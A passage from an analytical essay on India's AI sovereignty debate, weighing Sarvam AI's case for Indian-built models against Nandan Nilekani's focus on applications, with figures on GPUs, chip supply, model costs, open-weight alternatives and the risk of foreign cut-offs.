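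The case is weaker evidence of how much damage a cut-off does. Nayara did reduce production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara is also unusual among Indian companies in having Rosneft as a major shareholder. The legal action seems to have worked quickly, probably because Microsoft was free to restore the services. An Indian court could hardly have restored Fable 5 in June, since Anthropic would have had to break American law to comply.

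An Indian supplier might not have behaved any better. HCLTech has many European clients, and if it ran AI systems for a sanctioned refiner, its lawyers would have the same worries as Microsoft's. Nayara needed copies of its data and software that it could use without the supplier. For AI, that means downloading a model, whether Indian or foreign.

### Data and the "digital colony"

Raghavan was already warning in February, before the funding round and the US order, that India could become a "digital colony". He repeated the warning in October, as Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported, and again at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November.

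In a November speech covered by Business Standard, Raghavan said that when Indians put questions to a foreign AI system, its developer uses them to train better models, which attract still more users. He compared this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, saying that now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had used nearly the same words in Mumbai in October 2024, saying that India "should not export data to import intelligence", according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that India would need to follow this advice.

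Developers can improve a model by studying how people use it. If a farmer has to rephrase a question in Marathi three times before getting a useful answer, only a developer who sees the failed attempts can learn from them. ChatGPT's huge Indian audience gives OpenAI far more of this data than Sarvam is likely to get. But AI companies don't train on everything they receive, and their contracts with business customers commonly rule out training on those customers' data.

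The comparison with cotton is also flawed because data can be copied. A bale shipped to Manchester was no longer in India, but a bank whose staff use ChatGPT could keep a record of their questions and, with the right permissions, let Sarvam train on it too.

The data argument justifies Indian data centres better than it justifies Indian models. When Sarvam's Token Factory opened to customers on the day of Raghavan's speech, six of the eight models on offer were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*). If an Indian company puts a question to the copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi on Sarvam's machines, the data stays in India and Moonshot learns nothing from it, even though the model is foreign. For India to gain the improvement Raghavan describes, an Indian developer still has to train on that data, so his argument again depends on having people who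 know how to train models.

### Who controls each layer

Raghavan told Business Today that India has to build sovereignty across six layers. It controls some of them already.

| Layer | Who controls it in India now | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Indian power companies and grid operators | Already domestic, but AI needs steadier supply near data centres |
| Chips | American designers, chiefly Nvidia | Indian chip designs and a factory able to make them |
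| Running chips at scale | Mostly Indian data-centre companies, some with foreign partners | More experience, better reliability and longer contracts |
| Models | American developers for most use; Indian companies own some smaller models | Stronger Indian models, which need money, data and researchers |
| Platforms | Largely Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Indian services good enough to make customers switch |
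| Applications | Many Indian companies, often using foreign platforms | Software that can move from one model or platform to another |

India has enough electricity for its present AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, networking and cooling roughly doubles that. If all of the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs were H100s, they would need about 53 megawatts, while India has more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity. Even the one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance is planning at Jamnagar would need about 0.2 percent of that capacity. Supplying a gigawatt to one site without interruptions is harder. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis says in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that power and grid reliability could become as serious a constraint as the GPU shortage.

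India is weakest at the chip layer. The mission's first round of bidding brought in 18,693 GPUs, 77 percent of them Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to figures in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Raghavan concedes that India is "not in that race today", though he thinks that could change in about five years.

The government has a similar timetable. The IT minister hopes India will be self-sufficient in chips in about six years, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg. On 31 August the government launched Semicon 2.0, a $13.4 billion fund that covers up to half of chip designers' early costs and 30 percent of capital spending by makers of chip equipment.

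That seems very optimistic for AI processors. The large factory Tata is building in Gujarat was designed for 28-nanometre and older technology, several generations behind the process used for the H100. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own either and relies on TSMC in Taiwan. In five or six years India might have designed a competitive AI chip, but a factory abroad would probably still have to make it.

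In the third layer, India has had trouble using the chips it already has. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October, and the government was planning to encourage the mission's suppliers to sell capacity abroad. By August the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. All 38,000 chips could provide that in about ten days. The total apparently leaves out the developers of foundation models, since Sarvam's first allotment alone was about 18 million hours. Even with Sarvam's hours added, the chips could provide the total in about a month.

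Yet Indian founders were complaining in November that GPUs were hard to get. Singh's interviews suggest why. Many of the mission's chips are better suited to inference than to training large models. One consultant said a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to fine-tune a model. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer. He called building compute "the easy part" compared with running it dependably. Raghavan is right that India needs more compute, but start-ups also need to be able to count on it for six months.

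A data centre in India may also have foreign operators. Nvidia is to run its own cloud service inside Yotta's new cluster, under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion. G42, an Emirati technology group, has agreed to set up a large supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. Joshi cites that project as an example of "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts foreign dependence but spreads it among partners and sets the rules at home. Raghavan's column is compatible with this approach, although he sounds more ambitious in his speeches.

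He doesn't include capital in his list of layers. Krishnadevan observes that a "sovereign" company like Sarvam has American venture funds among its investors. The funds can't switch off Sarvam's models, but the company may need their money again in its next funding round.

### If chip exports stopped

If the United States stopped all sales of AI chips to India, the chips already there would keep running, probably for years. Huang said in February that "even our six-year old GPUs in the cloud are completely consumed" and that rental prices were rising. He has a reason to say that his products last, but customers would not rent old chips if they were useless. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, is more pessimistic, estimating that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. On these figures, an H100 installed in 2025 should remain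 useful until sometime between 2031 and 2033.

Some would fail sooner. If 5 percent of the 38,000 chips broke each year and India could not replace them, about 28,000 would still work after six years and 25,000 after eight. The failure rate could be higher, especially for chips that run hot around the clock.

The 14,376 H100s and H200s from the first round could still provide about 126 million GPU-hours in their first year, more than seven times the 16.7 million estimated above for the final run of a trillion-parameter model. So an export ban would not prevent Sarvam from finishing a model of that size, or Indian banks from using it.

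But India's supply of chips would then slowly shrink while Indian demand kept growing and developers elsewhere moved to faster chips. The remaining supply could maintain existing services for perhaps six to eight years, but anyone trying to catch up with the leading models would probably feel the loss within two or three. Services that Nvidia operates in India could stop immediately.

The US government has restricted chip exports even when the supplier objected. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, but still had to take a $4.5 billion charge because of new export controls in April 2025. India has much better relations with the United States than China does, so a complete ban seems unlikely, but India would have little say in the decision.

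Nvidia's purchase of 1.66 percent of Sarvam does not change this much. The stake is far too small to give Nvidia control, although it may have unpublished contractual rights. Nvidia's power over Sarvam comes mainly from selling it chips, and it had that power before August. Huang has described the appeal of investing in customers: "we get a share of their company".

Nvidia's stake might help Sarvam get chips when they are scarce. Nvidia said in August that supply was limiting its growth, and it has some reason to help a company it partly owns. But the $25 million investment is tiny for Nvidia, which had revenue of $96 billion in the quarter to July. The investment would also offer almost no protection against an export ban. Nvidia could not keep its access to a Chinese market that Huang valued at $50 billion, so it is unlikely to win an exception for Sarvam.

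### Researchers

Indian AI executives disagree about whether the country has enough talent. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the voice AI company Gnani.ai, told Business Today that talent was India's biggest advantage. Subbarao told Singh that India was short of researchers who work on new model designs, training data selection and how models work internally.

They may be talking about different people. India has very many software engineers, but few have trained a large model from scratch. Even Sarvam, probably India's best-known team, had a core of only about 15 people working on its language models.

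There seems to be no reliable count of such researchers in India. The closest figures are for students supported by the IndiaAI Mission, who include more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 PhD students, according to veda.ng, an unofficial site. The PhD students are the most relevant group. If one in ten went on to train large models in India, there would be 50 of them, more than three times Sarvam's core team. Many will presumably take jobs abroad or work on something else.

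These students need GPUs to practise on, and they have received very few. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite the news site ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Developers of foundation models were due to get 83 percent of the computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 percent, or about Rs 10 crore. At the mission's average price of Rs 115 an hour, that would pay for 100 GPUs for a year if the subsidy covered the full cost, or 250 if it covered 40 percent. Sarvam was assigned 4,096 GPUs for six months.

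Subbarao also warned that more hardware would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages: "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". Collecting and choosing that text also takes skilled people.

### National champions

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, which is one reason to give most of the chips to a few companies. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY made this argument to Singh, saying that "scale compounds disproportionately" in frontier models. Joshi reports that India's sovereign AI sector has raised over $5.5 billion across 1,700 firms. That average of about $3.2 million per firm would barely cover the final training run of Sarvam 105B at market prices.

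The government already concentrates its support, as the 83 percent figure shows, but it has been less good at providing the long-term money Raghavan wants. The mission spent only Rs 19 crore in its first year, and the government cut the second year's budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). Companies can't plan a training programme around a budget that may shrink by more than half. Even if the mission spends all of its Rs 1,000 crore budget for the third year, it will have used just 18 percent of its five-year total by March 2027.

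In one sign of improvement, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and pass it on to users. At Rs 115 per GPU-hour, this would cost about Rs 1,000 crore a year, as much as the mission's entire current budget, before any payments from users.

The government could pick the wrong company. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that an AI industry needs many experiments, most of which will fail, and that committees allocate scarce computing power poorly. If each promising company has a 20 percent chance of building a model that Indian banks and ministries can rely on, backing three instead of one raises the chance of at least one success to 49 percent. This assumes that their chances are independent and that a third of the money is enough for each.

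Whether a third is enough depends on the goal. The rough estimate above put all the computing for a trillion-parameter model at about $100 million. The mission's $1.1 billion could fund several attempts at that, so the government would not need to back only one company. If the goal is to match the leading American companies, even giving one company the whole budget would be far too little, because it is less than 0.2 percent of the $757 billion that Business Today gives for the United States. Backing a single company makes sense only for goals between these two.

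The government can also limit the damage from a bad choice by tying payments to milestones and taking shares in the company. Because Sarvam's main models are open-weight, India would keep them if the company failed, though it might lose the team. In the June interview, Raghavan did not say how India should choose its champions or when it should stop supporting one. An obvious rule would be to renew support only after independent tests. Sarvam 105B trailed several open models of similar size in the tests published in April.

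It is also hard to separate a champion's public and private work. When critics attacked Sarvam for offering Chinese models, the government denied that the company had misused the mission's support, as Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported. The denial may be true, since Sarvam paid for the service's GPUs privately, but every rupee the state spends on training Sarvam's models frees a rupee of the company's own money for other work.

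Raghavan and his co-founder own 38 percent of Sarvam, which would gain from almost everything he recommends. In February he urged the government to become the first buyer of Indian AI, which he said would make "companies like us able to pay the bills", according to Business Today (2026). Anyone can check the facts of the Nayara case and the June order without trusting him. Officials would find it harder to judge which companies to fund as champions, because Sarvam knows far more about its own prospects than they do.

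## Whether India should build models or concentrate on using them

Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of Infosys, thinks India should leave the largest AI models to richer foreign companies and concentrate on using AI. He has good evidence on price, and foreign models now handle the major Indian languages fairly well. His position is weaker on access, as the US order in June showed. But open-weight models already give India much of the protection it would want from models of its own. The case for building Indian models therefore depends on what they add to that protection, and on the skills of the people who train them.

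### Nilekani's position

"We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM," Nilekani said of India in May 2024, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*. An LLM is a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT. Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world* covers the same speech, and its title includes a phrase he has repeated since, "use-case capital of the world". A use case is a practical job for a technology, such as telling a farmer, in Marathi, when to expect rain.

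He was blunter that October, at a Meta event in Bengaluru. "Let the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley do it, spending billions of dollars," he said, as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’*. He still wanted Indian developers to build small models quickly, using well-chosen data and training text generated by the large foreign models.

One of his reasons is cost. TelecomTalk quotes him predicting that four or five companies would spend $200 billion on the next large model. He also regards these models as commodities, products so alike that customers choose between them on price. If he is right, a company that spends billions on a model may never earn the money back, and a company selling crop advice can switch to whichever model is cheapest.

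His other main reason is India's record with public digital systems. Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026) reports a February speech in which he pointed to the 1.4 billion people enrolled in Aadhaar and to the UPI payments system. Spreading a technology that widely takes institutions, policy and long negotiations with existing businesses, and India has done it before. But Lokmat Times reports him saying that the cost of inference has to fall dramatically, because a service that spends Rs 500 on one customer's query is "not going to work".

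The June order did not change his conclusion. On 6 August he said that infrastructure "eventually gets commoditised" and that the value would shift to applications, according to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). On 13 October he told the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that nobody can bottle up AI, that many more chips are coming, and that no single winner will take the whole market (Prokerala's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026)). He does not discuss the order in either report.

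Nilekani has a commercial interest here, just as Raghavan does. Infosys makes money by installing technology that other companies make, and at the October forum he said that it could expect more work. But he is hardly an opponent of Sarvam. He backed AI4Bharat, where one of Sarvam's founders started out. The EkStep Foundation, which co-hosted his speech in May 2024, later paid for millions of minutes of calls by Sarvam's voice agents.

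### The comparison with American spending

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital items, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is up to about $740 billion, or $84 million an hour. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of the $309 million Sarvam raised in three hours and 40 minutes, and of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in about 13 hours.

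This is a fair measure of how far India is from matching the American companies, but a poor guide to whether it can afford useful models. Most of the new buildings and chips will serve cloud customers around the world for years, and only some will train models. The four companies spend in two minutes what the final training run of Sarvam 105B cost, which was about $2.9 million at market prices by the estimate given earlier.

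Smaller models cost far less again. Take a language model with 3 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens, the amount of Indian-language text Sarvam once assembled. The same method gives:

6 × 3 billion × 2 trillion = 3.6 × 10²² operations

That would take about 33,000 H100 hours and cost roughly $49,000 at the IndiaAI Mission's lowest bid. Even if a team spent many times this amount on experiments and failed attempts, the model might still be cheap.

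Good data is harder to get than computing power. *AI for India* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, describes how the Indian Institute of Science collects speech for its Project Vaani. Local organisations recruit people in 160 districts and show them pictures of things like a nearby temple or bridge, using up to 2,000 pictures per district. The speakers describe the pictures in their own words. Having them read a text aloud would be easier, but it would exclude people who cannot read and lose much of the variation in dialect. Somebody then has to transcribe the recordings.

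The American spending could help countries that do not join in. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five biggest spenders, a group that includes SpaceX, spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If they have built too much, computing prices will fall, so Indian companies will pay less and the spenders' shareholders will bear the loss. Otherwise, the American companies' models may pull further ahead.

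In January 2026, the Indian government's economists took much the same view as Nilekani. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey, warns that trying to close the gap with the leading models would have "prohibitive fiscal costs". It recommends small, specialized models that can run on phones and ordinary computers.

The economists supported this with a simulation of Indian data-centre companies over ten years. The companies had trouble borrowing at first, but for most of the period their main problem was getting GPUs. Cheaper finance did not help much, because it left more companies waiting for the same scarce chips. The economists call this a stress test, not a forecast. They also assumed strong demand throughout, but by October officials were complaining that too few people used the IndiaAI Mission's chips.

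### Adapting open-weight models

Manabendra Saharia, a civil engineer at IIT Delhi, told Shaastra that India faces a "false choice" between competing with the leading models and adapting other people's foundation models instead of building its own. His laboratory has trained a 300-million-parameter model of India's terrain and is now attempting one with 3 billion.

Adapting someone else's open-weight model, as Sarvam did for its translation model, is still the quickest way to get a capable one. A November 2025 article in Mint defended starting from Google's Gemma, arguing that India does not have "the luxury of building from scratch, in isolation". The Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* calls the alternative "vanity-driven AI nationalism".

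An adapted model gives its user more control than a foreign company's hosted service, but less than a model trained from the start:

| | Hosted foreign model | Adapted open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Not the copies people already have | Only if someone else owns it |
| Can data stay on the user's machines? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
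| Can the user change its behaviour? | Within limits | Yes, by further training | Yes |
| Does the user know the training data? | No | Seldom in full | Yes |
| Can the user choose the tokenizer? | No | With difficulty | Yes |
| Who makes the next version? | The foreign developer | The foreign developer | The user's own team |

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Organiser's *Crafting Indigenous Gen-AI ecosystem in India* (2025) says that DeepSeek's answers favour China's position on Kashmir and on Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Running the model on an Indian server does not remove the bias, because it is in the parameters. Further training can correct the answers that someone thinks to test, but nobody can test every subject. Such bias matters a great deal for a public information service in Arunachal Pradesh, but very little for a program that sorts invoices.

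A cautious user could choose an American or French model instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 scored well above Sarvam 105B in April's independent tests. A company can already keep one Chinese and one American model on its own machines, which makes it safe from sudden orders by either government without needing an Indian model.

However, developers could stop releasing open models. Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science who founded the AI company ZenteiQ, told Shaastra that companies release them to improve their own "ecosystems" and may no longer want to share once they have collected enough data and feedback. Ganesan is building a competing product, but companies do have the incentive he describes.

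If that happened, the models already published would keep working, and users would lose only later improvements. An Indian bank could keep sorting claims with its 2026 model for years, but a software company would fall behind sooner because its foreign competitors would have better tools. The government chose Sarvam in April 2025, and Sarvam's team, which had already trained smaller models, unveiled its 105B model ten months later. Without such a team, India would need longer to respond. This is a good reason to keep at least one team training models, though not necessarily to pay for a trillion-parameter model.

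Countries can also build models together. BharatGen, the university consortium, has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to train a shared base model. Each would keep its own data and computing and could train its own version. It is unclear whether the seven governments can agree on the shared model's design.

### Price per task

Opponents of building models say that an Indian model cannot compete on price. Kiran Gajendra, a network and security architect in the United States, argues in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) that no investor would fund an Indian developer of a leading model, because it would have to compete with the free versions of American assistants and every Chinese open-weight release. Sarvam's round is only a partial counterexample, because HCLTech, which provided nearly half of the money, wanted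 new business as well as a financial return.

Supporters reply that AI bills are rising. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) reports that large models are becoming more expensive to run. In October, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, said it had frozen pay rises because of its AI costs, according to an IANS headline. HCLTech's chief executive expects his clients' bills to rise too, even if tokens get cheaper.

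If an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 to complete a job, with no reuse of earlier work, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost Rs 495 at the prices Sarvam listed in late 2026. That is about the amount Nilekani considered impossible for mass use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost Rs 33.50 and Sarvam 105B Rs 22.50, both at introductory rates. The large saving comes from choosing a smaller model, and DeepSeek's Chinese model provides most of the saving that Sarvam's does.

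These are prices per attempt. The Sarvam model could fail 20 times and still cost less than one success by Kimi, provided that software can recognise the successful attempt. If an engineer has to check each one, her time will soon cost more than the tokens. Nilekani is therefore mostly right on price, except for text in neglected scripts such as Odia, where Sarvam's tokenizer alone reduces the cost severalfold.

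### Quality in Indian languages

Foreign models can fail badly in India's smaller languages. Shaastra gives the example of *hari ba*, the name Ho speakers in Jharkhand use for the edible flowers of the amaltas tree. When asked how to cook it, an AI model treated the name as a misspelling of a Hindi name for mixed vegetables and gave a stir-fry recipe. A community worker who wanted the Hindi word for *gein*, a wild mushroom, could not find a model that could translate it.

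Sarvam's models might well fail too, since Ho is not among the 22 languages that the company tests. The models lack Ho text and speech to train on, and once somebody collects and publishes this data, Google can use it as easily as Sarvam can. Collecting data, which Nilekani emphasizes, would therefore address the problem more directly than building a larger Indian model.

Some failures have more to do with daily life than with language. Manu Chopra, co-founder of the data company Karya, points out that a model that recommends Tylenol, an American brand of painkiller, is little help to a farmer. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, says that nobody gets accurate answers in Marathi about a Maharashtra government order on water "by calling a foreign API". A model does need the order to answer accurately, and much of that material does not yet exist in usable digital form. If someone digitised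 the order and supplied it with the question, a foreign open-weight model could probably answer too.

The gap between Indian and foreign models has become small in the larger Indian languages, as the speech and database tests described earlier showed. Raghavan conceded in November that foreign models "have become better in Indian languages". He maintained that AI for India has to be native to those languages, and said almost 57 percent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, as Business Standard reported.

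Many Indians already use foreign AI assistants. In 2025 Organiser cited a study in which only 31 percent of Indians had used generative AI, and suggested that foreign models' poor grasp of Indian languages and culture was holding people back. But India was already DeepSeek's fourth-largest market, with about 43 million website visits, and ChatGPT now has an estimated audience of hundreds of millions in the country. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that use of the company's models for coding had doubled in India in a few months, according to The Core.

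These figures show that a great many Indians find foreign models good enough, but they show much less about why others don't use AI at all. Language may put those people off, but so may cost, a poor connection or having nothing they want to ask. A trial could help separate these causes by offering people in the same villages a free telephone service, with an Indian model answering half of them and a foreign model answering the rest.

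### Security of supply

A week after the US order, the brokerage Bernstein urged India to build its own foundation models, calling AI "the next fighter jet." *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026), an IANS report, quotes Bernstein's warning that Indian companies could end up with systems "one or two generations" behind those in the United States and China. An Indian start-up with excellent engineers would then lose to a foreign one with better tools.

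The danger is plausible, but Indian models would not remove it soon. Sarvam 105B already trails the leaders by at least as much as Bernstein fears. Fighter jets are also a poor comparison, because anyone can download and copy an open-weight model. Bernstein suggests building specialised models for healthcare, industry and defence from data that only Indian organisations have, which is quite close to Nilekani's preference for small models.

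Nilekani's claim that nobody can bottle up the technology is right about models that developers have already published, but it was wrong about Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June. The technology's eventual spread would have been little help during those weeks to a company whose product depended on that model.

Gajendra's comparison with oil is more useful. Before February 2022, Russia supplied about 2 percent of India's crude imports. Discounts made it the largest supplier within a year, but after Washington sanctioned two Russian oil companies in late 2025, Russia's share fell below a quarter. Indian refiners could change suppliers because they buy from around 40 countries. Models are fairly similar, since a company can keep several and switch between them. Switching suppliers of AI chips is harder, because only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing them and only three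 make the memory they need. If Gajendra is right, India gains more security from having several models and a reserve of chips than from one excellent Indian model.

### Skills

Those who want India to build models also argue that the country learns by doing so. The Economic Survey has doubts about large models, but says in a footnote that current efforts "will definitely result in the acquisition of valuable process knowledge" that other projects can use. *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, an article in Outlook Business, responds directly to Nilekani, arguing that good models need inventive people more than endless resources.

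Some of this knowledge is hard to pass on in writing. Shaastra's *Made-for-India AI* (2026) describes wootz steel, which craftsmen in southern India made for some 1,500 years without the method taking hold elsewhere, because it depended on local ores, charcoal and exceptional skill. The principles of AI are public, but knowing why a training run on 4,000 chips has started to go wrong is closer to the steelmakers' skill.

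People who adapt existing models also learn a good deal, but they don't practise pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A country that wants this skill should give many people a chance to practise it. By the earlier estimates, the final run of a trillion-parameter model costs as much as about 24 runs the size of Sarvam 105B. The smaller runs would train more engineers, and the work could continue if a few runs failed.

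ZenteiQ shows that such work does not have to compete with ChatGPT. Its team of 33 is building a model for engineers, who might ask it how hot a new battery would get under ten different conditions. The model would choose the simulations, run them and compare the results, which takes an engineer many separate calculations today. ZenteiQ plans to release the model early in 2027, so there are no results yet.

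### Money for putting AI to use

Money spent on training models can't be spent on using them. The government's support for its 12 model developers comes to about Rs 2,194 crore. At one rupee a minute, the price of the EkStep calls, that would buy nearly 22 billion minutes of conversation with a voice agent, or about 15 minutes for every person in India.

Fortune (2025) makes the general case for this kind of spending, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain power from new technologies mainly by spreading them through the economy, and less by inventing them first. The IndiaAI Mission's subsidies seem to favor building models over using them, since Nagaland Post also reports a higher rate for training foundation models than for running them.

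Still, another Rs 2,194 crore probably would not have spread AI much faster. Nilekani himself says that the hard part is institutions and negotiation. Sarvam's agent for village officials needed better reference material before it was reliable, and buying more minutes of use before then would only have produced more wrong answers. The government also could not have redirected most of the money in Sarvam's round, because it belonged to private investors. Without the deal, HCLTech might have paid out its $150 million as dividends.

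### Facts and acceptable risk

The columnists who joined the argument after June disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) argues that India should aim to keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes, rather than to build the best model. Srinivasan wants at least two credible Indian models by 2030, along with fallback systems that critical services have tested. Gajendra wants public support for Indian developers to have a firm end date, because decades of protection left India with outdated cars and telephones before the crisis of 1991. The essayist achyut fears dependence as much as Raghavan does, but warns that underpowered attempts to catch up will fail.

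Krishnadevan separates two motives that others treat as one: governments want control, while investors want returns. A national model could therefore be worth having even if it never makes much money. That would justify public spending on Sarvam, but not HCLTech's investment, because its shareholders expect a return.

Several of the disputes are about facts. Tests can show whether Indian models are cheaper per finished task or better in Tamil, though the answers will change as new models come out. Researchers could also measure how soon engineers who trained at Sarvam start or join other Indian projects.

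The dispute over security is partly about how much risk to accept, and a rough calculation shows how likely a cut-off from foreign models would have to be to justify the spending. The government's Rs 2,194 crore is about $230 million, and India's economy is worth roughly $4 trillion a year. If a cut-off would cost 0.1 percent of that, or $4 billion, and Indian models prevented the whole loss, the spending would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off during their useful life were above about 6 percent. If companies could limit most of the damage with open-weight models, and Indian ones prevented only a quarter of the loss, the chance would have to be above 23 percent.

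These numbers are matters of fact, although nobody knows them well, and the share of the damage that open-weight models would prevent matters as much as the chance of a cut-off. People who agreed on every figure could still choose differently. Homeowners buy fire insurance, even though it costs more than they can expect to claim, because a fire would ruin them. A defence ministry might reasonably think the same way about AI, but a retailer that can manage for a month with last year's model has no reason to.

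The Economic Survey calls full self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient" but also warns that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", a line quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* recommends at least a basic capability in computing, data, models and applications in case India ever loses access to all foreign AI at once. Despite its weaknesses, Sarvam 105B probably already meets that standard for models.
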